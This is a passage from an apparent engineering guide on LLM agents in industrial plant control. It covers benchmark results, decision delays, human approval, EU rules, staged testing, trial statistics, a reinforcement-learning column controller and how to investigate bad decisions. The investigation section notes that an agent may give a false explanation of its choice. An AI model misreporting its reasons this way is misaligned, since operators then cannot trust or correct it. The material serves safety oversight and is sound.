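| Mistral 7B | 7 (76 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (405 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (361 s) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 (138 s) | 15 (164 s) | 12 (109 s) | 7 (90 s) | 9 (191 s) |

No check worked best in every case. The LLM judge raised the number of stops from 9 to 11 in GPT-5 nano's first campaign and from 13 to 15 for Llama, the smallest model. In the first campaign, it approved some proposals that led to stops and rejected others that could have helped. The rules cut Llama's stops from 13 to 7 but raised Qwen's from 7 to 8. Mistral had seven stops with every check, even though the slowest check took six times as long as the fastest.

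Much of the benefit came from having an agent at all. With only command limits, the agents ended with 7 to 13 stops instead of 18. Further checks helped most where agents did worst without them, with the smallest model and with repeated decisions. The result for repeated decisions makes sense, because an agent that can act every five minutes has more chances to upset a recovering plant. But the two campaigns also differed in how the software diagnosed faults and explained rejections, so the results can't show how much the frequency of decisions mattered.

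Adding the simulation to the rules gave more stops in three of the five rows and fewer in only one. The fallback may be part of the reason. T4 rejects any action whose simulation crosses a protective limit, even if the action would delay a stop that is coming anyway. After four failed attempts, the digital twin set-up can send the best option it found, but the ADMIT set-ups send nothing, which does not make a plant safer when it is already heading for a stop.

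Most of the differences are too small to rank the checks, because each combination ran only once per scenario. The set-ups also differed in ways other than the check. For example, the ADMIT record may have helped Llama write a usable command in the first place. Vyas and Mercangöz helped write *ADMITBench*, so this isn't an independent test of the gates.

### When a decision arrives too late

The decision times in the table did not affect the number of stops because the simulated clock paused during each decision. They would matter in a real plant.

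The reflux pump failure is the hardest case for timing. The plant stops 6.9 minutes after the pump fails. In a separate test, the monitor took up to 2.0 minutes to confirm this fault, which leaves as little as 4.9 minutes to decide, check the decision and act.

| Agent and check | Average decision time | Time left before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, rules | 28 s | 266 s |
| GPT-5 nano, digital twin | 118 s | 176 s |
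| Qwen3 8B, rules | 219 s | 75 s |
| Qwen3 8B, digital twin | 336 s | None, 42 s too late |
| Mistral 7B, digital twin | 405 s | None, 111 s too late |

The GPT-5 nano times come from the second campaign. The averages cover all 20 scenarios, so a decision about a single pump may be quicker. But the table leaves out the time the spare pump needs to restore the flow. The twin's results for Qwen and Mistral therefore depend on a pause that no real plant could provide.

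The remedy depends on which step takes the most time. With GPT-5 nano and the digital twin, simulation took 117 of the 147 minutes that the agent spent on decisions in the second campaign, so a faster simulator would help most. Qwen, Mistral and Llama ran on a local graphics processor, where one call took between 22 and 115 seconds, so faster hardware would help them.

A time limit is safer than a limit on the number of attempts, which can still allow too long a delay. Four proposals at 115 seconds each take 460 seconds before any check has run, which is longer than the plant has. In *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), control passes to a safety fallback if the agents find no acceptable plan within a set time. The study reports that small LLMs decided fast enough for two simulated processes, a mixing unit and a stirred reactor.

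A slow decision also uses old data. Du and Chan describe an LLM's thinking time as a delay in the control loop, with the answer based on the plant's state when the call began and the previous settings in force until the answer arrives. If the product pump has failed, the drum gains 1.22 kmol a minute, so after 336 seconds it holds 6.8 kmol more than the agent's data show. Software can reduce this problem by starting the simulation from the state it expects the plant to be in when the command arrives, and by repeating the quick rules immediately before sending the command.

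Sometimes it is better not to use an LLM. Many plants start a spare pump automatically when the duty pump stops, which takes one fixed rule and almost no time. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) advises against using an LLM where existing rules already cover the problem, where the process needs a response within milliseconds, or where the range of faults is narrow.

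### Asking a person

An operator may know things that no program can check, for example that a technician is working on the spare pump. Approval is therefore most valuable when the operator knows something the agent doesn't and has enough time to use it.

The main weakness of having a person approve an agent's commands is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this with a simulated flight task. Participants who had a highly reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to report. They also followed its wrong recommendations, even when accurate instruments contradicted the aid. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. The task wasn't plant operation and the aid wasn't an LLM, but the situation is similar.

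Evidence from control rooms would be better, but it is scarce. Misra and colleagues warn that operators may trust a wrong proposal stated confidently and ignore a right one stated hesitantly, but their framework includes no tests of operators. CISA and its partner agencies warn that people who rely on AI can miss whatever the AI missed and lose the skill of running equipment by hand. They recommend training operators to check an AI's output against other sensors and their own senses.

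Bad proposals may also be rare, which makes them hard to catch. At the rates in the earlier interlock example, an operator would see a hazardous set-point change only about once every seven weeks, after hundreds of good ones. Even if the operator caught half of the hazardous changes, the interlock would still have to act three or four times a year.

Time pressure makes this worse. With Qwen and the rules, the reflux pump case leaves 75 seconds for the operator to notice the request, read it, check the spare pump and answer, and for the pump to restore the flow. An approval in those conditions adds delay and probably little scrutiny.

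The request should therefore show how much time is left and which independent reading would reveal a mistake. The designers must also decide what happens if nobody answers. The plant will stop if the software sends no command to the spare pump, so starting the pump without an answer may be reasonable. The software should wait for an answer before doing something that is hard to undo, such as discarding a batch.

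### The researchers' case and the official guidance

In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues argue that LLMs can help with faults that have no written recovery procedure, because they can combine alarms, diagrams and operating instructions. Their main safeguard is that the LLM never has "execution authority". Every proposal goes through a separate check, and rejected proposals return to the LLM with the reason. If the LLM runs out of permitted attempts, an engineered fallback takes over.

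The check should match the kind of action. Rules suit a choice between a few operating modes, while a set-point change needs a simulation because the process may be physically unable to reach a permitted target. A recovery that involves both kinds of action needs both checks, one after the other. A rejection should include which limit the proposal broke and by how much, so that the LLM needs fewer attempts.

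An agent with "no execution authority" can still affect the plant without a person approving each command, because any proposal the program accepts goes to the plant as a command. Under the four grades of authority in the first section, such an agent may change set points or command equipment alone, subject to a check.

The voluntary principles published by CISA and its partners in December 2025 state that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They advise operators of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delay. They also call for a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that trigger the change.

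The researchers and the agencies agree that an LLM shouldn't replace protective functions. They differ over commands that mainly affect production, such as a set-point change that keeps the plant running. The researchers would let a program approve these commands, while the agencies would generally want a person involved. The evidence for the researchers' view comes from simulations, mostly ones where the digital twin matched the plant perfectly or the clock paused while the LLM decided, so it can't yet justify removing the person from a real plant. But waiting for an operator would add to the delay that already concerns the agencies.

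In the EU, the law will determine part of this choice. The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Some summaries still give 14 January, which was the date before the text was corrected. An analyst should check for later amendments before relying on either date. The regulation covers machines such as robots and packaging lines, but a distillation column falls mainly under other rules, such as those for pressure equipment.

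Under the regulation, control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. If software performs a safety function, it must record data on its safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for a year. An independent body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour.

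An agent that only sets production targets, with independent interlocks below it, probably doesn't perform a safety function and so wouldn't need that assessment. An agent that decides how close a robot may come to a person probably would need it, if the agent counts as self-evolving. The wording doesn't make clear whether an LLM that doesn't change after delivery counts as self-evolving.

A plant owner can also take on a manufacturer's duties by modifying a machine. This can happen if the manufacturer didn't foresee the change, the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain new protective measures. Anyone adding an agent to an existing machine should determine before installation whether they would take on these duties.

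### Matching the check to the command

The choice of check depends on three properties of the command, and severity comes first. The analyst should ask what the command could do if every check before dispatch failed. If it could injure someone or break major equipment, the protection must not depend on the agent or on data that the agent also uses. If no independent interlock covers the hazard, the agent shouldn't have the command.

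The time available comes next:

time for checking = time to the limit − detection − agent's decision − time for the action to work.

A check that takes longer than this is useless for that fault, however well it performs in tests that pause the clock while it runs. The calculation should use slow decision times as well as the average, because decisions can be fast enough on average and still sometimes arrive too late.

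The harder an action is to reverse, the more certainty the check has to provide. Reversibility depends on the process as well as the command. An agent can restore a set point in a second, but during the drum leak this saves production only if the agent does it within about the first five minutes.

| Command | Severity if wrong | Time | Reversible? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a healthy spare pump | Usually low | Minutes | Yes | Command limits and rules, or a fixed automatic start without an LLM |
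| Change a level set point during a fault | Plant stop | Minutes to an hour | For a limited time | Rules from the hazard analysis, then a simulation if there is time |
| Send a doubtful batch to the main product tank | Large loss of product | Often hours | No | A laboratory measurement and human approval |
| Vent a reactor as its pressure climbs | Injury or damage | Seconds to minutes | No | Independent interlock; the agent may only advise |
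| Move a robot near a person | Injury | Under a second | No | Independent safety controller that limits speed and distance |

These are starting points, and the same command can need a different check when conditions change. If the product pump fails while the drum's level is in the middle of its range, there is time for a simulation and probably for an operator's approval. If the level is at 40 kmol, with about four minutes left, the approval may have to be skipped.

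Dropping the approval gives the agent more authority during an emergency. Misra and colleagues allow an agent's authority to shrink when conditions deteriorate, but not to grow because the agent claims to need more. Engineers should therefore decide in advance which commands may go ahead without approval when time is short. These could reasonably include starting a healthy spare pump, but not lowering a level set point, as the drum leak showed.

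## Testing an agent before it may act

Before engineers let an agent start a spare pump without approval, they need evidence that it will start the right pump in time and leave the pumps alone when nothing is wrong. They can gather this evidence in six steps, starting with inexpensive ones that can't harm the plant and moving to more realistic ones.

| Step | What the agent must show before the next step | What sends it back |
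|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Sound diagnoses and proposals for past faults, using only the data available at the time | Proposals that experts can't explain |
| Simulation with injected faults | Better results than no agent, and no hazardous commands | A plant stop that wouldn't have happened without the agent |
| Laboratory rig | Similar results with real sensors and a running clock | Much worse results than in simulation |
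| Shadow mode | Timely proposals on live data that operators would accept | Late or needless proposals, or one that breaks a safety constraint |
| Limited authority | Reliable use of a few reversible commands | An interlock activation that the agent caused, or operators who keep switching it off |
| Wider authority | The same evidence for each added command | Any of the above, or a change to the agent or the plant |

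An agent that fails a test should go back to the earliest step that could have revealed the problem. In shadow mode, for example, the agent runs on live data, but software only records its proposals. If the agent misjudges a sticking valve at this stage, engineers should add sticking valves to the simulation and repeat the simulation tests. Otherwise the next version will also encounter a sticking valve for the first time on the live plant.

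Testing an agent on recorded data shows what it would have proposed, but not what would have happened next. If the agent would have cut the feed when the operator started a pump, the recording doesn't show the effects of cutting the feed. Shadow mode, in which the agent makes proposals from live data but doesn't act, has a similar limit. Once the operator acts, the agent's later proposals are based on conditions that the operator's actions helped create.

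An agent in shadow mode also encounters few faults. If a plant has six serious faults in six months and the agent handles all of them well, its true failure rate on such faults could still be as high as 39%. Shadow mode is better for checking whether data arrive correctly, how long the agent takes to make a proposal and how often it proposes needless changes.

Before the agent gets any authority, engineers should practise switching it off halfway through a response. The agent's changes stay in force after it is switched off, as its feed cuts did in the vent scenario, so whoever takes over needs a list of them. Engineers can then give the agent narrow authority at first, for example by letting it move the drum's level set point only between 26 and 32 kmol, instead of between 16 and 40.

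### Choosing faults to inject

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the agent responds. The causal scenarios from the hazard analysis are a good source of faults to inject. The examples below use the simulated acetone plant.

| Kind of test | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Single fault | The product pump stops | Start the spare |
| Combined faults | The drum leaks, then the product pump stops | Don't lower the level set point; call a crew |
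| Silent fault | The spare pump reports that it is running but moves no liquid | Notice that the level is still rising, and escalate |
| Slow fault | The pressure sensor drifts by 1.2 bar over eight hours | Compare the sensor with other readings before the true pressure reaches its limit |
| No known recovery | The condenser loses four-fifths of its cooling | Escalate at once |
| No fault | The cooling water warms by 3 K | Leave the plant alone |

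Nobody can test every combination of faults. Fifteen faults form 105 pairs, and the second fault in each pair can start at any time after the first. The most useful pairs to test are those where one fault removes the remedy for the other, as when a pump fails and its spare has seized, or hides the other's symptoms, as when a drum leaks and its level sensor is stuck.

The starting state can matter as much as the fault. A failed product pump leaves much less time to respond when the drum is fairly full, so a test that always starts at the normal level misses the harder case. Engineers can randomize the starting level and the fault's size and timing.

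A simulator must track true and reported values separately to inject a silent fault. On a physical rig, a technician can create one by clamping a hose while the pump keeps reporting normal operation.

When the right response is to escalate, the test should give the agent a way to do so and score it on how early it escalates. The condenser faults stop the plant after 9 to 13 minutes, so escalating after eight minutes is nearly useless. An agent that always escalates would pass these tests, so the test set also needs recoverable faults that look similar at first. One example is a condenser that loses a quarter of its cooling, which the controller can probably compensate for by opening the water valve further.

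Testers should hide some faults from the developers, who could otherwise tune the agent to the test. In the AssetOpsBench competition, the public scores of plan-execution entries were poor predictors of their hidden scores.

### The run without an agent

Each scenario also needs a run with the same fault and starting state but no agent. Two of the 20 scenarios in *OperAItor* never stop the plant even without an agent, so an agent that gets through 15 scenarios without a stop has reduced the number of stops by only 13, from 18 to five. Comparing the two runs also shows when an agent does harm, as in the drum leak, where the agent's command made the plant stop 23 minutes earlier.

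Vyas and Mercangöz put the loss without an agent at $399,080. With checks on their decisions, the three stronger models recovered between $209,000 and $265,000 of that, or roughly half to two-thirds.

A second useful baseline is the simplest automation that could do the same job. Four of the 18 stops without an agent follow the failure of a single pump, and an automatic changeover to the spare would probably prevent them. The case for using an agent therefore depends on how well it prevents the other 14.

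No two runs on real equipment are identical. Engineers should therefore do runs with and without the agent in random order. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of a change in the weather for an improvement made by the agent.

### How many trials are enough

Ten successes in ten runs look convincing, but the agent could still be fairly unreliable. To find the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval, one looks for the success rate p at which ten straight successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

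p^10 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.69.

Each perfect score in Köhle and colleagues' simulated factory came from ten runs, so an agent that fails 30% of the time could still have earned one.

If a rare failure does not occur in n trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. The bound is found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is now the failure rate, and it is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

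| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If engineers change the agent after a failure, they have to start counting again, because the results belong to the old version.

At 20 set-point changes a day, as in the earlier interlock example, the 3,000 decisions needed to show an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 150 days. On a rig, 3,000 hour-long runs would take 125 days without a break. But that error rate was far too high for the interlock in the example. Restoring the interlock's old demand rate would require an error rate of 1 in 73,000, and showing that would take about 219,000 trials. That many trials are not feasible on a real plant, which is a strong reason to keep checks and interlocks that don't depend on the agent's error rate.

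### Repeated runs and single runs

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Running 20 scenarios 150 times each gives 3,000 runs but not 3,000 independent trials, because an agent that misreads a leak once will probably misread the same leak again. Handling a failed pump correctly 150 times is also no evidence that the agent can handle a leak.

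A standard correction estimates how many independent trials the runs are worth:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a scenario, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 40 independent trials.

Repeating tests can't make up for missing scenarios. Suppose one in ten of the plant's faults is of a kind the agent always gets wrong. A test on 20 randomly chosen faults will include none of that kind 12% of the time (0.9^20), and then no number of repeats will expose the failure.

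Repeating a test shows whether an agent responds consistently to the same situation. Consistency depends partly on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its text is. Köhle and colleagues set it to 0.3 instead of 0 so that their agents could try different recovery strategies in different runs. A plant should test at the temperature it will use in operation.

Engineers who run each scenario once can estimate an average across many different faults and find failures to investigate, but they can't tell whether a particular failure happened by chance. If the 20 scenarios in *OperAItor* were a random sample of a plant's faults, five stops would be consistent with a true stop rate between about 9% and 49%.

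Comparing two set-ups on the same scenarios is more informative, but small differences are still weak evidence. The rules cut the smallest model's stops from 13 to 7. If they prevented stops in six scenarios and caused none, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If they prevented seven and caused one, the figure is 7%. The full comparison tests four checks against command limits in each of five rows of results, and a difference this large could easily appear by chance in one of those 20 comparisons.

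### Two heaters and a fan

On a rig, the process keeps running while the agent decides what to do. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had LLM agents control two small heaters on separate laboratory boards. A fan blew on one heater throughout to imitate a fault. The agents had to hold the average of the two temperatures at a target by setting each heater's power between 0 and 0.3 W.

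One agent proposed the settings. Other agents checked that the average temperature would move towards the target and that the power was within limits, and sent bad proposals back. After a fixed number of attempts, the software applied the best settings so far.

The first trials were hard to repeat because room conditions, starting temperatures and response times varied. The researchers therefore built a digital twin of the heaters and paused it while the agents worked. They compared the LLM with a PID controller, a conventional feedback loop used throughout industry.

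| | Physical heaters | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, PID | 0.76 K | 0.21 K |
| Average error, GPT-3.5 | 1.03 K | 0.62 K |
| Average delay per decision | 34 s | 12 s |
| Range of delays | 11–73 s | 5–93 s |

The PID controller did better in both places. On the physical heaters, the agents planned each setting for the next 30 seconds but took 34 seconds on average to produce it. Vyas and Mercangöz say the delay was longer because the heaters kept warming or cooling while the agents worked. New readings then conflicted with the model's predictions, which led to more attempts.

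Some of the LLM's errors were about physics. In one example, its temperature forecast was 0.09 K too high at three seconds but 3.3 K too high at 30 seconds. In another, it gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. The target was the average temperature, so the LLM could score well even if one heater overheated.

The paper gives no success rate for the heater experiment. The 100% in its abstract comes from a different task, in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had to find a valid path through 180 diagrams of abstract states within five corrections. Even with no failures in 180 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 1.7%, and the diagrams included no plant physics. A small Llama model found a path in only 30% of the largest diagrams.

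The two researchers, at Imperial College London, have since simulated larger processes. They tested fault recovery in a mixing unit and a stirred reactor with Vyas and colleagues, and then built the simulated acetone plant. Their 2025 paper suggests that LLM agents may start as advisers in non-critical roles before they control a process.

### A distillation column under learned control

A more mature example of staged release comes from a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, though it doesn't involve an LLM agent. Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, used reinforcement learning to train a controller that sets two valves on a column that purifies butadiene. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, here in a simulator, and learns which ones earn a high score. Operators had been adjusting those valves about every 15 minutes because conventional control couldn't balance the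 liquid level against the use of waste heat.

The developers tried the algorithm in 2019 on a rig with three water tanks and artificial disturbances. The project for the column began in August 2020 (Yokogawa, 2022). The controller needed somewhere to learn, so the team started with a simulator. They then checked it against past data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and against live data, asking whether experienced operators agreed with its instructions.

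Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, adds that the team returned to training if the controller's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted. This reveals more than shadow mode because the plant responds to the accepted recommendations. Operators can still refuse any recommendation.

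The controller ran the column for 35 days from 17 January 2022, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. Fixed rules limited its commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control. The operators were nervous at first, even after six months of review. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall operators phoning several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

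Neighbouring 15-minute intervals share the same weather, feedstock and equipment, so the 3,360 intervals in the 840 hours may not be enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Counting days is more cautious. If failures came at random, 35 days without one would still be compatible with an average of one failure every 12 days.

The plant formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after nearly a year of testing in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than earlier manual operation, though other changes since then may account for part of the saving. By 2026, according to the plant's owner, the column had run this way for more than four years without problems caused by the model. However, a controller that failed once every 16 months on average could still run for four years without a failure. These accounts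 come from the supplier and its customer, and none lists faults deliberately introduced to test the controller.

Yokogawa has since introduced the algorithm at a Saudi gas plant. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes a three-phase introduction, again starting in a simulator. In early results, use of steam and of amine, the chemical that removes acid gas, fell by 10–15%, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces AI functions as a standard part of its main control system from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote and nobody reviewed before publication, says the new function uses the same algorithm.

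### What a simulation hides

The plant in *OperAItor* was simulated, and its digital twin was a perfect copy. Vyas and Mercangöz leave to future work differences between twin and plant, repeated runs, and the effect of the plant changing while the agent is still responding. With the heaters, even the PID controller's average error was 3.6 times as large on the physical boards as on the twin, which suggests how large the differences between a twin and real equipment can be.

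Noise in the readings makes a failure take longer to detect. If each reading of the drum's level has a random error of about 0.5 kmol, the difference between two readings has an error of about 0.7 kmol, so the 1.22 kmol that the drum gains in the first minute after a product pump failure could be noise. After three minutes the rise is unmistakable, but if the drum started at 40 kmol, most of the available time has gone.

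If equipment is worn, an agent's fix can pass a short test and still fail later. Suppose the spare product pump is worn and moves only 60 kmol/h instead of the 73.2 the drum needs. When the agent starts it, the level almost stops rising, which would pass as a recovery in a short test. But the drum still gains 13.2 kmol/h and, starting from its normal level, would reach its high-level interlock in a little over an hour.

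Simulations also tend to leave out people. A technician may have closed the valves around the spare pump, or an operator may change the same set point as the agent. Engineers can script some of these events, but having operators use the simulator alongside the agent will probably produce others that nobody thought to script.

To reduce these gaps, engineers can keep the simulation running while the agent decides, add noise, and vary the simulated equipment from run to run. The twin that checks the agent's proposals should have different settings from the simulated plant, and it should not automatically include every fault in that plant. An agent that succeeds only when the twin matches the plant exactly isn't ready for a physical rig.

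### When the model changes

A new model version can fail at a task where the old one succeeded, even if it is better in general. On the heaters' digital twin, GPT-4o had an average error of 0.82 K, compared with 0.62 K for the older GPT-3.5. The paper gives only one figure for each model, so the difference may be due to chance, but a plant that upgraded on reputation alone would have had no evidence of an improvement.

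Test results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. When the agent changes, engineers should rerun every scenario on the new version and list each case that the old version handled and the new one doesn't. Even if the average score is the same, the new version may have a dangerous failure in place of a harmless one. After these tests, the new version should go through shadow mode again before it is allowed to act.

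Frequent updates can prevent a plant from building a long record of any one version of a model. If a supplier replaces the model every three months, an agent that makes 20 set-point changes a day completes about 1,800 before the next replacement, well short of 3,000. To gather evidence from its own operation, a plant needs to be able to keep a version for as long as necessary and return to it if the next one performs poorly.

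A control model's record can easily mix results from different versions, as the Yokkaichi column shows. Yokogawa claimed in its 2023 announcement that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. It later reported that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after a shutdown. These statements can both be true, but in that case at least part of the later record comes from a different version than the one used in the 35-day test.

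## Monitoring decisions and investigating a bad one

An agent that passed every test can still start making bad decisions when a sensor drifts, a pump wears out or a supplier replaces the model. Engineers therefore need measures that reveal such trouble before production stops, and records that let them work out what went wrong.

### What to record for each decision

Suppose the product pump on the reflux drum fails and the agent starts the spare two minutes later. As in the earlier example, the spare is worn and moves only 60 kmol/h instead of the required 73.2. The record of that decision could look like this.

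| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Readings and their age | Drum level 32.6 kmol, 4 seconds old; product flow zero, 4 seconds old; spare pump listed as healthy, 9 days old |
| Stated belief | The product pump has failed and the spare will restore the flow |
| Options considered | Start the spare, cut the feed, call an operator, do nothing |
| Command sent | Start the spare product pump, 14:02:10 |
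| Expected effect | Product flow of 73.2 kmol/h and a steady level within three minutes |
| Measured effect | Product flow of 60 kmol/h, level still rising by 0.22 kmol a minute |
| Versions | Model, prompt, tools, permissions and randomness settings in use |
| Approval | No person; the command passed the automatic rules |

The worn pump becomes obvious only when someone compares the command's expected effect with the measured one. The software has to store the prediction before it sends the command, so that no one can fit the prediction to the result.

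An instrument should measure the effect of an action, because equipment can report success when nothing has moved. A broken conveyor segment did this in the simulated factory of Köhle and colleagues.

The age of each reading shows which ones may be out of date. In this record, the spare pump's status is the oldest reading and the one that was wrong.

An investigator who wants to rerun the decision needs the model's exact input and output text. Vyas and Mercangöz kept all of this text in their second campaign. Their software also stores the plant evidence in a hash-chained ledger, in which each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone later edits an old entry, the codes no longer match, but the chain can't show whether the original reading was accurate.

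### Checking the agent's explanation

An LLM's explanation of a choice is more text generated by the same model, and it may not describe how the model made the choice. Suppose the agent writes, "Product flow fell to zero. The spare was healthy, so I started it." An investigator can check the claim about flow against the flow meter's log, and the spare pump's condition against the maintenance records and the pump itself.

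The plant's records can't confirm that the agent started the spare pump *because* the pump was healthy. An investigator can test this by rerunning the decision with the spare listed as faulty. If the agent still starts it, the pump's status probably had little effect on the choice. The investigator should repeat the test several times, because an LLM can give different answers to the same question.

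An agent can make the right decision and still give a false explanation for it. If it started the right pump for a reason it didn't state, the plant still benefited, but the same reason may lead it to a wrong decision later.

### Measures that can worsen while the plant runs

Six measures can reveal trouble that availability leaves out.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
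| Decisions judged wrong | Wrong decisions divided by decisions reviewed | Reviewers who pick suspicious cases find a higher share than exists overall |
| Gap between expected and measured effect | Average size of the difference, at the time the agent predicted | A new disturbance can cause a gap after a good decision |
| Human overrides | Commands that people cancelled or reversed, per 100 commands | A low figure may mean that operators have stopped checking |
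| Interlock demands | The demand rate, with demands that the agent caused listed separately | Demands are rare, so a few quiet weeks prove little |
| Time to discovery | From when a wrong command took effect until someone recognised the error | It covers only the errors that someone found |
| Material made in between | Production rate multiplied by time to discovery | Mixing can make good material suspect too |

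Reviewing every decision may take too much time. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends the strongest monitoring where the stakes are high, the action is hard to reverse and the agent has broad freedom to choose its tools. The paper covers software agents, such as those that book flights, but the same factors matter in a plant. The paper also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that badly tuned alerts can overwhelm operators or miss failures.

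A plant could review every command that is hard to reverse and a random sample of the rest, and report the two results separately. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers judge 3 of 30 randomly chosen decisions wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%, so finding 4 the following week would not show that the agent had got worse.

### One week at 99% availability

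In this invented example, an agent on the machining line that makes 1,000 parts an hour corrects the tool offset 20 times a day to allow for wear. A correction of 20 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) should change the next part by 20 µm, so the gap between the expected and measured effect is easy to calculate.

| Day | Availability | Average gap | Overrides out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
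| Monday | 99% | 2 µm | 1 |
| Tuesday | 99% | 2 µm | 0 |
| Wednesday | 99% | 3 µm | 1 |
| Thursday | 99% | 5 µm | 2 |
| Friday | 99% | 6 µm | 4 |
| Saturday | 99% | 8 µm | 5 |
| Sunday | 99% | 9 µm | 6 |

The tool holder is working loose, so only part of each correction reaches the cut. The line stops for about 14 minutes a day throughout, so availability stays at 99%. Over the same period, the gap more than quadruples, and overrides rise from 2 in 60 commands in the first three days to 15 in 60 in the last three, an increase far too large to be due to chance.

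If only one measure worsens, the cause could be harmless. A new operator might override more often, or a batch of harder metal might respond differently to the same correction. When both worsen at the same time, someone should look at the machine.

If the plant had a rule to investigate once the gap reached twice its usual 2 µm, someone would have checked on Thursday evening. If inspectors find bad parts only at the end of Sunday, the line will have made another 71,000 parts. The plant should base the threshold on its own history, since if it is too low, people will keep being sent to check machines that are working properly.

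### Exposing a drifting sensor

The gap between expected and measured effect is only as good as the sensor that provides the measurement. If that sensor drifts, a mass balance can expose it, because liquid that enters a vessel must either leave it or raise its level. For the drum, the balance is

imbalance = (metered inflow − metered outflow) − rise in the level reading per hour,

with everything in kmol/h. It should be close to zero.

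Suppose the level sensor starts drifting upwards by 2 kmol/h. The controller keeps the reading steady by withdrawing 2 kmol/h more product, so the true level falls. The imbalance is then −2 − 0 = −2 kmol/h. If nobody notices, the drum reaches its low interlock limit in just under ten hours.

Flow meters also have errors. A 1% error on an inflow of 153.2 kmol/h is 1.5 kmol/h, nearly as large as the effect of the drift, so engineers should compare the imbalance with its usual value. If it has stayed near 1.5 kmol/h for months and drops to −0.5 within an hour, something has changed.

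The balance can't always identify the cause. A leak makes inflow exceed outflow, and so does a level sensor that drifts downwards. To tell them apart, someone can measure the level another way, for example from the pressure difference between the bottom and top of the drum. In the timber kiln, someone could have checked the humidity sensor by weighing a few boards. If the boards had lost weight too fast while the humidity reading stayed normal, that would have suggested the sensor was wrong.

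A statistical monitor can apply the same idea to many readings at once. The one on the simulated acetone plant calculates Q, which measures how badly the readings fit their usual relationships, and T², which measures how far the plant has moved from normal while keeping those relationships. When Vyas and Mercangöz tested the misreading pressure sensor, Q rose first, and the larger rise in T² came only after the controller acted on the false value. A high Q with a nearly normal T² is therefore a reason to suspect a sensor.

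Such a monitor could still miss a slow drift if engineers regularly retrain it on recent data, because it would learn to treat the drift as normal.

### Investigating a bad decision

Exponent (2026), a consultancy that sells failure investigations, recommends treating an AI failure like a major engineering incident instead of a software bug. Its first steps are to prevent further harm, save the data and build one timeline that covers the AI, the other software and the physical equipment. Adapted to a plant, an investigation has six steps:

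1. Contain the equipment and the suspect product.
2. Preserve the records.
3. Rebuild the timeline.
4. Find the first wrong decision.
5. Replay it with alternatives in a simulator.
6. Ask why the checks let it through.

Containing a bad decision includes removing the agent's authority and reviewing the set points it left in place. Product made since the last measurement known to be good is suspect, and that measurement may have been taken hours before the alarm.

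Some evidence disappears quickly. A controller may overwrite its detailed data within hours, and a supplier may replace the AI model. Resetting an interlock or dismantling a pump can also destroy evidence, so someone should photograph the equipment and copy the data first.

The clocks on different machines are often out of sync. If the clock on the agent's server is 90 seconds ahead of those on the plant's controllers, a command that caused an alarm can look like a response to it. Investigators can align the logs using an event that appears in all of them, such as a pump stopping.

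Looking for the first wrong decision means working forward from the last moment when everything was normal and judging each decision only by what the agent knew or could have checked at the time. Investigators who work backward from the damage tend to stop at the most dramatic mistake, which may have resulted from an earlier one.

The replay has two parts. In the first, investigators give the same model the same input perhaps 20 times. An agent that makes the bad choice 19 times has a consistent flaw, while one that makes it once has a rare one that a single retest would probably miss. Exponent suggests fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, so that results are repeatable.

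In the second part, investigators simulate the plant with different commands. A simulation service that Vyas and colleagues built for checking actions in advance would suit this well. It takes the fault, the starting conditions, the controllers' modes and a timed series of actions, then returns how the plant would behave over time. Before trusting the results for other commands, investigators should check that the simulator reproduces what happened under the original one.

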